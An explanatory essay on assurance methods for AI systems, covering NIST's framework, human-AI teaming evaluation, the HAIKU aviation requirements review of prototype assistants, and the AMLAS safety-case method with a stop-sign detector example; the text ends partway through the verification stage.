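# Assurance methods for trustworthy AI designs, from prototype to deployment

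## What assurance means, and the stages from prototype to deployment

Assurance means using evidence to give people justified confidence that a system has the properties its makers claim for it in a stated use. Engineers assured software this way long before they turned to artificial intelligence (AI). Many AI systems that now need assurance operate alongside a person, such as a pilot, an air traffic controller or a nurse, so the evidence has to cover the person as well as the machine.

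Take a hospital that must decide whether to switch on a warning tool. The tool takes in pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results, and alerts ward staff when a patient looks likely to deteriorate within hours. On the developer's archive of old records it flagged 90% of the patients who went on to deteriorate, and only 10% of the others. (The tool is imaginary, and so are all its figures.)

That is a good laboratory score, but it is weak evidence of how the tool would perform on the hospital's own wards. Half the patients in the archive deteriorated, so nine alarms in ten were correct. On the wards, perhaps 20 patients in 1,000 deteriorate. The same tool would then raise 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only about one alarm in six would be correct. Nurses also already spot some of these patients without the tool, and they will answer some alarms and ignore others. To justify switching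 the tool on, the hospital needs evidence about its own patients and about its nurses at work with the tool.

*The AI Assurance Landscape* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024), written at the US research organisation MITRE, defines AI assurance more widely, as a process of discovering, assessing and managing risk throughout a system's life so that the system benefits the people it affects. This definition includes fixing problems as well as gathering evidence about them. In practice the two go together, since a hospital that finds a fault will want it fixed before asking for more evidence.

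### Verification, validation and trust

Verification means checking that a system meets its written requirements, and validation means checking that it is fit for its use. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes its definition of validation from the international standard ISO 9000: objective evidence that a system fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. The warning tool could pass verification and fail validation. Suppose the specification calls for an alarm within a minute of each new blood result, and the tool always meets that limit. It would still be of little use at night if the wards take no blood between midnight and six.

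Usage varies a good deal. *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024) connects validation with evaluating the model and verification with its design. Machine-learning engineers also use "validation set" for data they hold back during training, but a high score on it is not validation in the ISO sense. NIST has asked for public comment on the definitions in a draft testing framework called the TEVV-Athlon (TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, validation and verification). Anyone who reads "validated" in a supplier's brochure should therefore find out what the supplier did.

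Tests also differ in purpose. In prototype evaluation, or formative evaluation, a team tests an unfinished design to find out what to change. Assessors carry out final validation, or summative evaluation, on the finished design to decide whether it is fit for its intended use. Five nurses and a rough mock-up may be enough for prototype evaluation, because even one nurse misreading the screen shows the designers something to fix. Final validation needs a frozen design, typical users, and a pass mark that the assessors set beforehand. If designers change the tool in response to a test, they can't also count that test as final validation, because it was done on an earlier version.

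Trustworthiness, the degree to which a system deserves reliance in a given use, is also distinct from trust, which is a person's attitude towards the system. Nurses may trust a poor tool because its screen looks professional, or distrust a good one because using it embarrassed them in the first week. RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the body that convenes British research on responsible AI, describes trust as contextual and changeable, and ties trustworthiness to the conditions for which a system was designed. A questionnaire that shows high trust is therefore evidence of the nurses' attitude, and other tests are needed to establish whether the tool deserves it.

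### From a principle to a pass mark

A design framework is a set of principles, requirements or checklist items that people use to guide and judge the design of a trustworthy AI system. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a much-used example. According to the web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency released it on January 26, 2023, for voluntary use. It has four functions: govern (how an organisation handles risk), map (the context of use), measure (analysing and monitoring the risks) and manage (putting resources where the risks are greatest). It also names seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

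- valid and reliable: it does the job it is meant for, and keeps doing it
- safe: it does not put people, property or the environment in danger
- secure and resilient: it resists attacks and recovers from upsets
- accountable and transparent: people can get information about it, and somebody answers for what it does
- explainable and interpretable: users can learn how it reached an output and what that output means
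- privacy-enhanced: it limits intrusion and leaves people a say over their own data
- fair, with harmful bias managed: its makers look for discrimination and reduce it

NIST treats the first as the base on which the others rest, and accountability and transparency as bearing on all the rest.

These four functions come from version 1.0, which NIST is replacing. The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a notice on the web edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current name for AI. The diagram on the announcement still shows the four functions.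 Version 1.0 remains the finished edition.

Other frameworks are more detailed. Ward and colleagues reviewed about 50 documents and identified 66 specific needs in 11 categories. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, lists 165 requirements in eight areas. But a longer list doesn't by itself set the standard a system must meet. NIST leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement, which is reasonable for a voluntary framework that has to serve every sector. As a result, two hospitals could both follow the framework faithfully and hold the same tool to quite different standards. RAi UK finds broad agreement on the principles but says they are difficult to apply, because somebody has to link each one to something measurable, case by case.

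For the warning tool, "valid and reliable" is too broad to test. The first step is to turn it into a requirement by specifying the use: the tool shall alert the responsible nurse at least four hours before any unplanned transfer of an adult from a general ward to intensive care. The second step is to turn the requirement into an acceptance criterion by adding a measure, a pass mark and test conditions. For example, over a full year of admissions to this hospital, the tool must give timely alerts for at least 85% of such transfers, with no more than two false alarms per nurse per shift. Without the limit on false alarms, the developer could meet the 85% target by setting the tool to alert for nearly every patient.

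The criterion also determines how much data the hospital must collect. If the tool catches 18 of 20 patients, it scores 90%, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well) runs from about 68% to 99%. If the tool still scored 90%, the hospital would need roughly 140 cases to raise the bottom of that range to 85%. At 20 cases per 1,000 admissions, that means about 7,000 admissions.

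Other characteristics go through the same two steps:

| Principle | Requirement | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The tool serves all groups of patients about equally well | Miss rates for men and women, and for each age band, differ by at most 3 percentage points |
| Safe | Staff know when the tool has stopped working | In each of 50 staged data failures, a notice reaches the nurse in charge within a minute |
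| Accountable and transparent | One named clinician answers for the alarm setting | Assessors can trace every change of setting to that clinician's signature |

The check for accountability is a document review, which produces no score. Levene and colleagues sort the principles into technical ones such as robustness, socio-technical ones such as algorithmic fairness, and social ones such as accountability, and propose metrics only for the first two groups. Even where a metric exists, someone has to choose the passing threshold. A UK government framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, includes a sample result in which a model misses 5% of cases in one group and 9% in another. That gap of four percentage points would fail the criterion in the table but pass a laxer one, and statistics can't determine which criterion a hospital should use.

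Under the same UK framework, teams write down their performance targets at the planning stage, before there is a model to test. This is good practice because people who have already seen a score find it easy to believe it is high enough. Buyers also have a part in setting targets, and in April 2026 NIST began work on guidance to help operators of critical infrastructure communicate their trustworthiness requirements to developers in a form developers can act on.

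### What can still change, stage by stage

Engineers often describe a design's maturity using technology readiness levels (TRLs), a nine-step scale that NASA devised for space technology. The scale runs from a basic idea at level 1 to a system proven in operation at level 9.

At levels 1 and 2 the warning tool is a concept on paper, and everything is still open, including whether the hospital would do better to hire more night nurses. Approving the tool by mistake wastes some development money, but a mistaken rejection is harder to notice because nobody records the patients the tool would have saved.

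At levels 3 and 4, the tool is an early prototype, a model that runs on old records, perhaps with a mock-up of the screen. The designers can still change the data, the alarm threshold, the layout and the division of work between nurse and tool. Most mistakes at this stage only lead to rework, but a poor choice of what to predict can do more damage. A model trained on past transfers to intensive care will reproduce past decisions about whom to transfer, including the bad ones. If nobody questions the choice of what to predict now, it will carry over into the later stages.

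By levels 5 and 6, real operators work with a full prototype in a realistic simulation. The model and its data source are now hard to replace, but the wording of alerts, the procedures and the training are still easy to change. If the team misses a flaw in how nurses and the tool work together, that flaw will remain as the tool moves towards use on a live ward. The levels are not rigid, and some teams bring operators in sooner. The EUROCONTROL paper describes simulations with licensed pilots and controllers for designs still at a fairly early stage.

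Preparation for use covers levels 7 to 9 and includes final validation. The hospital connects the tool to live data, perhaps first in a silent trial, which hides the outputs from the staff who make decisions. It then tries the tool on one ward and later on others. The hospital can still adjust the threshold, the staffing and the rules for who answers an alarm, but if the model changes, the evidence about the old one may no longer apply. At this stage, accepting a bad tool harms some patients, and rejecting a good one leaves others without a warning.

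The TRL scale ends at operation, but evidence is still needed because the mix of patients shifts, the laboratory buys new equipment, and the supplier updates the tool. The UK framework calls for new tests whenever the data, the model or the software around it changes, yet RAi UK warns that many systems go into use without a clear plan for continued evaluation. The hospital can switch the tool off at any time, but a late withdrawal carries its own risk because the nurses may have given up the extra rounds that the tool replaced.

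A readiness level describes maturity, and a mature system can still be a poor one. The level also applies to a particular use. A tool at level 9 in one hospital may be closer to level 7 in another, where the patients and the record system differ. A project can also climb the scale more than once. Levene and colleagues describe the life of an AI system as a loop, in which a problem at any point can send the team back to earlier work.

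### Why people and AI need evidence of their own

A human-AI team is one or more people and an AI system whose work on a task depends on each other. Its joint performance is how well they do the task together, and tests of the AI component (the trained model by itself) can't predict it. A little arithmetic shows why. Let *s* be the share of deteriorating patients whom the tool flags, *a* the share of those correct alarms on which nurses act, and *u* the share of the unflagged patients whom nurses spot for themselves. The share *J* that the ward catches is then

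*J* = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *u*

Component tests supply *s*, here 0.9. The other two numbers depend on how these nurses work with this tool, so old records can't supply them, however many there are. If nurses act on 95% of correct alarms and spot 60% of the patients whom the tool misses, the ward catches about 92%. But suppose false alarms wear the nurses down until they act on only half of the correct ones, and they come to assume that a patient with no alarm is fine, so they spot only 30% of those the tool misses. The ward then catches 48%. If the same nurses caught 60% before the tool arrived, the ward now catches fewer patients than it did without the tool, even though the model performs exactly as well as it did in the laboratory.

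Those figures reflect two effects. The person changes the consequences of the AI's errors, as when an alert nurse catches a patient the AI missed or dismisses a false alarm. The AI also changes how the person acts, through habit, workload and misplaced confidence. The formula is a simplification, since it omits the time that false alarms take from other patients.

How designers divide work between people and AI also matters. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes an assistant that helps a flight crew choose a new airport, with the crew staying in charge and negotiating the answer with it. Another assistant handles repetitive tasks in an air traffic control tower and can take certain actions unless the controller vetoes them. A bad suggestion from the first assistant has no effect unless the crew accept it, whereas a bad action by the second goes ahead unless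 somebody notices in time. The paper also notes that airlines initially had a spate of automation-assisted accidents after adopting "glass cockpits", which have electronic displays. NIST therefore wants measures of accuracy to consider human-AI teaming as well as the usual error rates.

A hospital, an airline or a regulator can draw on these kinds of evidence:

- expert review of the design against a list of requirements
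- tests of the AI component, and the safety case built on them (a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting)
- users' ratings of a prototype
- controlled experiments on people and AI working together
- human-in-the-loop simulations, in which trained operators work with the system in a simulated operation
- trials in real use, and monitoring after release
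- interviews, document checks and outside review

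## Expert review of the design against a list of requirements

Expert review can provide evidence about how people and AI would work together before there is a working system to test. A small team goes through a list of requirements, usually worded as questions, and decides whether the design meets each one. *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) describes who should take part. A specialist in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and with each other, leads the review. The design owner explains what the system is for, and an AI developer explains what the model can and can't do. The team also includes at least one operational user, such as a working air traffic controller, who has already tried the design in a simulation or a mock-up.

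The team marks each requirement as met, not met, not applicable or too early to judge, and records why. If it is too early to judge a requirement, the team reconsiders it at a later review or includes it in the next trial with users. If a requirement is not met, the design needs to change, and Kirwan and colleagues see these changes as the reason the exercise is worth doing.

### The HAIKU requirements

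The fullest published example comes from HAIKU, a European project that built prototype AI assistants for pilots, controllers and airport staff. The project ran from September 2022 to August 2025 and cost about €8.2 million, of which the EU paid €5.8 million, according to *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*, its page in TRIMIS, the European Commission's transport research database.

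The project began with an existing checklist from European air traffic management and added questions about trust, explanations and AI failure. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* lists the resulting 165 requirements. The table divides them among the eight areas and shows the TRLs at which each area matters most. The sample questions are paraphrases.

| Area | Requirements | Main stage | Sample question or topics |
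|---|---|---|---|
| Human-centred design | 5 | All | Do end users take part in looking for hazards? |
| Roles and responsibilities | 30 | TRL 1–2 onwards | If the AI hands back control unexpectedly, does the person have enough information to take over safely? |
| Sense-making | 44 | TRL 3–4 | Can the user see which data the AI ignored? |
| Communication | 21 | TRL 3–4 | Do users know what the AI records about them, such as speech or eye movements? |
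| Teamworking | 11 | TRL 3–4 | Are there enough skilled people to recover the situation if the AI fails? |
| Errors and failure management | 13 | TRL 5–6 | Have users seen examples of wrong advice in training? |
| Competencies and training | 18 | TRL 7 onwards | New skills and training needs |
| Organisational readiness | 25 | TRL 7–9 | Staffing, user acceptance, ethics and well-being |

These counts add up to 167, two more than the stated total. The stages are approximate, and reviewers have to use their judgement. Staffing, for example, belongs to the last area, but the paper advises looking at it early because it can make a project fail.

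Of the 165 requirements, 51 also appear in guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the EU's civil aviation regulator. Many of the others concern matters outside EASA's current focus, such as staff competence and whether the organisation is ready for the system. The shared requirements may need revision because EASA is still developing its rules. It published its guidance on human-AI teaming in March 2024 and states in the foreword that the guidance is not yet definitive. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026 it released a further draft for comment that extends the guidance to advanced automation (EASA, 2026).

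### EASA's six categories

How closely a team needs to examine roles and handovers depends on how much the AI does on its own. EASA sorts applications into three levels, each with two categories. The tower examples in the table are imaginary.

| Category | Relationship between person and AI | Example in a control tower |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The AI augments what the person can perceive or analyse | It highlights an aircraft that is approaching unusually fast |
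| 1B | The AI helps the person to decide and to choose an action | It offers two possible landing orders |
| 2A, cooperation | The AI carries out tasks towards the user's own goal, under a fixed division of work, and reports what it does | It reorders the queue on the screen under agreed rules |
| 2B, collaboration | Person and AI pursue a shared goal, share a picture of the situation and can divide the work afresh as they go | It negotiates the order with the controller and takes over tasks when traffic builds up |
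| 3A | The AI decides and acts, and the person can override it | It runs the queue under a supervisor |
| 3B | The AI decides and acts, and the person can't override it | It runs the queue alone |

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0, for AI that gathers and analyses information without any link to a decision.

The step from 2A to 2B worries human factors specialists most. According to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, no AI system in civil aviation yet shares tasks with pilots or controllers on its own initiative, negotiates with them and changes priorities. Experience with ordinary automation therefore offers less guidance from 2B upwards.

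### A worked example: the Intelligent Sequence Assistant

The Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA) is a HAIKU prototype for tower controllers at single-runway airports. It uses a neural network to predict when aircraft will need the runway, and recommends an order for landings and take-offs. The order appears as numbers on the electronic strips, one per aircraft, that controllers already have on their screens.

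Suppose a Ryanair flight is due to land, then a KLM flight to take off, then a British Airways flight to land. The British Airways aircraft comes in faster than expected, leaving too short a gap for the KLM take-off. ISA moves the British Airways flight up to second place, marks its strip with an upward arrow and can show a short explanation. If the controller does nothing for a short time, the new order takes effect.

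HAIKU puts ISA in category 2A, which fits EASA's definition because ISA has a fixed job and doesn't negotiate. But the category gives little indication that ISA treats silence as consent, which is probably the riskiest feature of the design. An older ten-step scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan captures this feature better, because its sixth step is a computer that allows a limited time for a veto and then acts. Two assistants in the same EASA category may therefore need quite different scrutiny.

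The review team's answers below show how the marking works. The first five rows come from Kirwan and colleagues. The last two come from *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, which gives a single mark for three assistants together.

| Requirement, in brief | Mark | The team's reason, for ISA |
|---|---|---|
| All the necessary information appears, without clutter | Yes | Users found some levels of explanation unclear |
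| The new display doesn't get in the way of critical work | Yes | It is on the screen controllers already use, but explanation panels must not block their view |
| Colours, brightness and sounds follow human factors guidance | Yes/No | Magenta sets ISA apart, but contrast still needs testing, and there is no sound yet |
| Someone has evaluated fatigue from sustained use | Not applicable | ISA requires no sustained performance |
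| Users can tell when an alert is resolved | Yes | Arrows mark the new order, but some participants missed them in the first trials |
| Users can adjust the AI to explore other options | No/To be decided | Controllers can't change its parameters |
| The division of control changes during use, and it is clear who changes it | To be decided | A change goes ahead if the controller does nothing, and the controller can switch ISA off |

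The reasons are more informative than the marks. The arrows received a "yes", so a count of the marks would show that requirement as met, but a controller who misses an arrow may not know that the landing order has changed. Another team could also reasonably have marked the entry on fatigue "too early to judge", because a controller might have ISA running for a whole shift.

### From a timeline to a list of hazards

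A list of requirements covers the design feature by feature, and it can miss problems that arise from the order of events. For these the HAIKU team drew operations sequence diagrams, which set out what the person and the AI each work out and do, moment by moment. A much simplified version for the British Airways flight might look like this:

| Moment | ISA | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| British Airways speeds up | Calculates that the gap for KLM is too short | Still expects KLM to go second |
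| The new order appears | Shows the arrow and starts the time limit | Has to notice the arrow, then accept or reject the change |
| The time limit runs out | Puts the new order into effect | Holds KLM and lands British Airways, or, having missed the arrow, prepares to clear KLM |

Trouble could start in the last cell, because the controller and ISA may now be following different plans. With the sequence laid out like this, the team can check each step for things that could go wrong.

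One method Kirwan and colleagues used for this is SHELL, a model of what shapes human performance. The letters stand for software (here meaning rules and procedures), hardware, environment, liveware (people), and a second liveware for the other people someone works with. They used one scenario for each element.

For software, they examined the resequencing procedure, both when the controller follows ISA and when the controller disagrees and imposes a different order. ISA has to adapt to the controller's choice, and the controller has to keep track of what ISA is doing.

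In the hardware scenario, the connection between ISA and the screen fails. The display keeps showing the old order, with nothing obviously wrong, while the traffic moves on. The team concluded that controllers need a way to see at any time whether the connection is working.

For the environment, they considered unannounced traffic, such as aircraft from a flying school. These aircraft appear on the radar without an automatic strip, so ISA leaves them out of the sequence. The controller has to create a strip by hand and place it in the sequence when their workload is already growing. The proposed remedy was a function that inserts these strips automatically.

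The liveware scenario was a change of shift during a resequencing, when the incoming controller has to understand at once an order that is about to change. The solution was mostly procedural and included a short briefing about ISA in the handover checklist.

The team also used a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. Its users combine each step or flow in a system with guide words such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "late", then look for causes, consequences and safeguards. For example, if ISA's new sequence is late, it might reach the screen after the controller has cleared KLM to line up on the runway, with British Airways now too close behind. The designers could then block any change to an aircraft that already has a clearance. Controllers and pilots who had used the prototypes in simulations took part in the HAZOPs for ISA and two cockpit assistants.

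System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed, treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts draw who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. For each control action, they consider whether it could cause harm if it were missing, happened in the wrong circumstances, came too early or too late, or stopped too soon or went on too long. One of ISA's control actions is to put a new order into effect when the time limit runs out. This would be unsafe if the controller were busy with an emergency call and had not looked at the strips. The analysts would then trace the causes. A likely one is that ISA gets no feedback about whether anybody has seen the change, so the timer runs regardless.

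HAIKU chose STPA for a cockpit assistant that helps a crew divert to another airport. *Human-AI Teaming for Cockpit Assistance* (dos Reis, Villani and colleagues, 2024) describes including both the pilots and the assistant in the system being analysed, so that the researchers could redesign the division of roles. They hoped to use the same analysis later as material for certification, but had not finished it in 2024.

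These methods prompt people to think of hazards, and they depend on what those people know, which is limited for AI. According to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, analysts have no good model of when a particular kind of AI will fail in a particular setting, and they know even less about how people and AI fail together. Analysts usually list these joint failures as "complacency", but nobody can yet predict from a design how complacent its users will become.

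### What the reviews produced

Between December 2023 and January 2025 the project applied the requirements to ISA and to the two cockpit assistants, typically in a full day with each design team. Kirwan and colleagues put each analysis at one to five days, plus preparation. This takes less work than building a simulation. The review is also quick, since a seven-hour day allows about two and a half minutes for each of the 165 questions, although teams can skip those that don't yet apply.

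The most detailed results are for FOCUS, which helps a lone pilot recover from a sudden shock such as a lightning strike. In *FOCUS*, Duchevet, Vo and colleagues describe startle as a very rapid defensive reaction that can partly or totally incapacitate a pilot. FOCUS uses sensors to detect startle, tracks where the pilot is looking and highlights the instrument that needs attention.

The review of FOCUS raised 27 issues for the designers to consider, as possible design changes or as points to test in the next round of simulations. The refinements that followed included:

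- how the display shows whether the assistant is on or off
- spoken guidance to direct the pilot's attention
- measures of the pilot's workload
- a HAZOP to find ways the assistant could fail, and ways to recover

The designers also took up some harder problems. A pilot who follows highlights from one instrument to the next may lose track of the overall situation, and in an emergency FOCUS could interfere with other alerts. The published account doesn't give the outcome for each of the 27 issues, so we can't assume that all of them were faults that the designers corrected.

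It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the review. Pilots in the first round of simulations had already suggested a voice to back up the visual cues, and the team added one, but the same feature is listed among the refinements from the review. The simulations and the review probably helped each other, which is good for the design but makes it hard to know what a review alone would find.

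There is less detail on the other assistants. The diversion assistant's team found the questions on roles and sense-making useful, while ISA's team found the questions on teamwork and failure useful. HAIKU also reviewed an airport safety tool at TRL 7. That discussion turned to staffing and training, as expected from the list's staging.

### How good is the evidence for the method?

The main evidence for the review is that the design teams called it straightforward, useful and even provocative. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* judged the requirements by whether they led to new insights and improvements that convinced the project teams. Designers can judge well whether a suggestion helps them, but they can't judge what the review missed, since nobody present thought of it. The published accounts of the method also come from people who helped to develop it.

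HAIKU had no comparison group. A team that spent the same day discussing its prototype with a couple of controllers, without a list, might have found most of the same issues. The project also did not report how many hazards the reviews missed.

Both could be measured fairly cheaply. One way is to have two teams review the same design separately and compare their findings. If the first team finds *a* issues, the second finds *b*, and *m* are common to both, a rough estimate of the total number is

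*N* ≈ *a* × *b* / *m*

If the teams find 24 and 20 issues, and 16 are the same, the estimated total is 30, of which they have found 28. If only 8 are the same, the estimate rises to 60, of which they have found 36. The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that all issues are equally easy to spot. Both teams will miss a hazard that everybody finds hard to imagine, so the true total is likely to be higher than the estimate. Another check is to compare the review with what goes wrong in later simulations and count the problems that the reviewers could have foreseen but didn't.

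Some of the marks would also benefit from a second opinion. One requirement asks both whether users trust the AI without trusting it too much and whether they learn to recognise when it malfunctions. The three assistants received a joint "yes". The reason given is that pilots and controllers didn't over-trust the assistants because they knew they were using prototypes, and that nobody had taught these users to recognise faulty behaviour. So the answer to the second question is no, and users may start to over-trust an assistant once it is a certified product that has been right for six months.

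A review can identify a weakness in how a person and an AI will work together while it is still easy to fix. But the reviewers' marks are predictions. A "yes" to the question of whether controllers can catch ISA's errors is an informed opinion, and only a test with controllers can measure how often they do. Such an opinion is often enough to justify changing a prototype, but it is weak evidence for approving a finished design.

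### What developers say they lack

A list of requirements also gives limited help to a developer who accepts a requirement but doesn't know how to meet it. Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming*, studied this problem in JARVIS, another EU-funded project building assistants for cockpits, control towers and airports. They ran a 25-minute workshop with 20 practitioners, including engineers, AI assurance experts and managers. Participants wrote down their own and their teams' concerns, then split into groups to discuss an assistant that no one in the group was working on. The group that identified the most challenges won a badge.

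The workshop produced 103 statements, which two human factors experts independently sorted by topic. Their agreement was rather poor at first, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.59 (1 is perfect agreement), but rose to 0.79 after they merged 19 topics into 13. Human-centred design came up most often, with 15 mentions, followed by trust (11), interaction (10) and human capabilities (9). The content of the statements is more useful than these counts, which are a weak guide to importance because the workshop was short and the contest rewarded quantity.

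Developers wanted to know how to show operators enough information without swamping them, how to build trust, measure it and repair it after a mistake, and how much an assistant should change its behaviour during use. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues compared the workshop with a 2022 report by the US National Academies, a large survey of research needs in human-AI teaming, and found that clear guidelines on such changes don't exist yet. Developers were also unsure what to do when an assistant stops working, whereas the Academies' report concentrates on detecting bias and making the AI aware of its limits. They worried about data law too, because an assistant like FOCUS needs to record a pilot's body and gaze, and designers would like to know what the law permits before they build the feature.

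Some of them also questioned whether categories 2A and 2B describe teaming well enough, and one asked, "Do we want an AI teammate or do we want a smart system?" Many regarded their current products as clever tools, still several steps from being teammates. The category names are easy to confuse, and the paper's own discussion reverses EASA's usage by calling 2A "collaboration" and 2B "cooperation".

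The HAIKU list covers most of these subjects, but often without giving specifics. One requirement is for advice to arrive in time for the user to weigh it, and another is for "sufficient" displays that show the state of the system without any AI in between. A tower team still has to decide how many seconds the user needs and which displays are sufficient. The JARVIS developers likewise needed more clarity on how to test and validate the way a person and an AI work together.

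## Tests of the AI component and the safety argument built on them

Expert reviewers can predict how a design will behave, but a team has to run the AI component on data to measure how often it is wrong. Someone then has to explain why those tests are relevant to the intended use. Engineers in aviation, rail, defence and nuclear power write that explanation as a structured argument called a safety case.

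### The parts of a safety case

A claim is a statement that is either true or false. The context specifies the system, use and setting to which the claim applies. The argument gives the reason for believing the claim, usually by splitting it into smaller claims. Evidence, such as test results or records, supports the smallest claims directly. An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on but does not prove.

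The hospital's warning tool had to notify the nurse in charge within a minute in each of 50 staged data failures. A small safety case built on that test might look like this:

- claim: if the tool stops working, patients are no worse off than before the hospital had it
- context: version 2 of the tool, on the general adult wards of this hospital
- argument: a breakdown is dangerous only if nurses go on relying on the tool, so it is enough to show that (a) the nurse in charge hears of it within a minute and (b) the nurses then go back to their old rounds
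- evidence: for (a), the log of the 50 staged failures; for (b), the record of unannounced drills on two wards
- assumption: each ward always has a nurse in charge, who carries the ward phone

Writing the case out like this makes it easier to challenge. If two wards share one nurse in charge at night, the assumption is false and (a) is in doubt. Tests of the software can't support (b), because (b) is about what nurses do.

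Engineers often draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard style of diagram with boxes for claims, context and evidence. They also save work by reusing patterns, which are arguments with blanks to fill in. But Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues warn in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025) that a reused argument can be dangerous in a system it doesn't fit.

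### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for building the safety case for a machine-learning component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues designed it to run alongside development (*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, 2021). The team fills in one argument pattern at the end of each stage, and the completed patterns together form the component's safety case.

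| Stage | Question | Evidence produced | What sends the team back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | What must the component do for the whole system to be safe? | Descriptions of the system, its setting and the component; the safety requirements on the component | Later work reveals a hazard that the first analysis missed |
| 2. Safety requirements | Which measurable properties of the model would meet those requirements? | Requirements for performance and robustness; results of expert review or simulation | A model could reach the target figures and still leave the system unsafe |
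| 3. Data management | Are the data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough? | Data requirements with reasons; three separate datasets; a log of how the team made them | The data have gaps, such as too few images of heavy rain |
| 4. Model learning | Does a candidate model meet the requirements on data it didn't learn from? | A log of design decisions; internal test results | No candidate passes, so the team revisits the data or the requirements |
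| 5. Verification | Does the chosen model meet them on data its developers have never seen? | Independent test results, sometimes with mathematical proofs; a log of how testers kept the data separate | The model fails under some conditions |
| 6. Deployment | Does it still meet them on the real hardware, inside the real system? | Integration test results; a list of assumptions to monitor | The hardware can't run the model well enough, or an assumption fails in use |

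### The stop-sign detector

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with an object detector for a self-driving car. The detector draws a box around each object in the frames from a video camera and names the object. The example covers only stop signs, and its figures are illustrative.

In stage 1 the team works down from the car to the component. It decides how many stop signs per 1,000 miles the car may miss, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver, and then considers how many signs the car will meet, how many frames it will have of each, and how far it needs to stop. This leads to three safety requirements:

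- SR1: the detector finds any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres
- SR2: the chance of reporting a stop sign that isn't there is below 1% in each frame
- SR3: the detector places a sign within 1.2 metres of its true position

These figures can only be interpreted in the context of the whole car. At 30 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame would mean detecting a nonexistent stop sign about every three seconds, so the car has to combine several frames before it brakes.

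The 95% in SR1 could apply to each sign separately or to the pooled frames from all the signs. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 80 metres in just under six seconds, which gives about 170 frames of each sign. If the 95% applies to each sign, at least 160 or so of those frames must be correct. If the frames are pooled, a detector that is correct in every frame of 19 signs but misses the twentieth entirely also scores 95%. The words "any stop sign" favour the first reading, but a test report that gives only the pooled percentage would not show whether each sign reached 95%.

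In stage 2, the team translates these requirements into terms that suit a model. The performance requirement, MLR1, is a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. A detector scores well on this measure if it finds the signs, raises few false alarms and draws boxes that overlap the true ones. The robustness requirement, MLR2, is that the model maintains this score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, daylight, damage to the sign and objects in front of it.

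Paterson and colleagues require a justification that 0.90 is high enough to satisfy SR1 to SR3. This matters because a detector can pass MLR1 and still fail SR1. For example, a detector might find stop signs in 92% of frames, with well-placed boxes and no false alarms, but miss the other 8% at any setting. Its average precision would be about 0.92, above the threshold, but it would miss too many signs to satisfy SR1. The team would have to raise the 0.90 threshold or add a separate requirement for missed signs.

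Stage 3 sets five data requirements, and in the example the available data don't fully meet them.

| Data requirement | State of the data, and the response |
|---|---|
| DR1: images are representative of the camera on the car | They come from a different camera, with comparable performance and the same resolution |
| DR2: all the signs are ones found on UK roads | The images come from Germany, so the team has to remove irrelevant signs |
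| DR3: each box encloses the whole stop sign, even if something hides part of it | The labellers had training, and the team checked a random sample of boxes |
| DR4: every sign in the Highway Code has the same number of images | Some wildlife warnings were scarce, so the team merged them into one class; it also discarded surplus speed-limit signs |
| DR5: there are images for each viable combination of the conditions in MLR2 | Images of heavy rain were scarce, so the team added synthetic ones |

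Merging the wildlife signs satisfies DR4 partly by changing what counts as a sign, and somebody should check that the car doesn't need to distinguish deer signs from toad signs. DR5 is very hard to meet because the stated ranges have four levels each for rain, fog and glare, and three each for daylight, damage and obstruction, which makes 1,728 combinations before the team rules out impossible ones. A dataset could include plenty of fog, darkness and damaged signs but no damaged sign in fog after dark. Hawkins and colleagues give a similar example with 16,856 combinations, and advise teams to search for gaps systematically and explain why any that remain don't matter.

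In stage 4, the team trains many candidate models, in this case starting from a network previously used in a self-driving truck. It keeps the models that meet the requirements on internal test data and chooses among them by weighing missed signs against false alarms.

Verification in stage 5 focuses on difficult conditions, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. Testers increase the simulated fog until the model's score drops below 0.90, which in the illustration happens at 0.5 on the testing tool's scale. The model meets the requirement if fog on the car's roads stays below that level. Otherwise the team has to improve the model or restrict where the car may drive.

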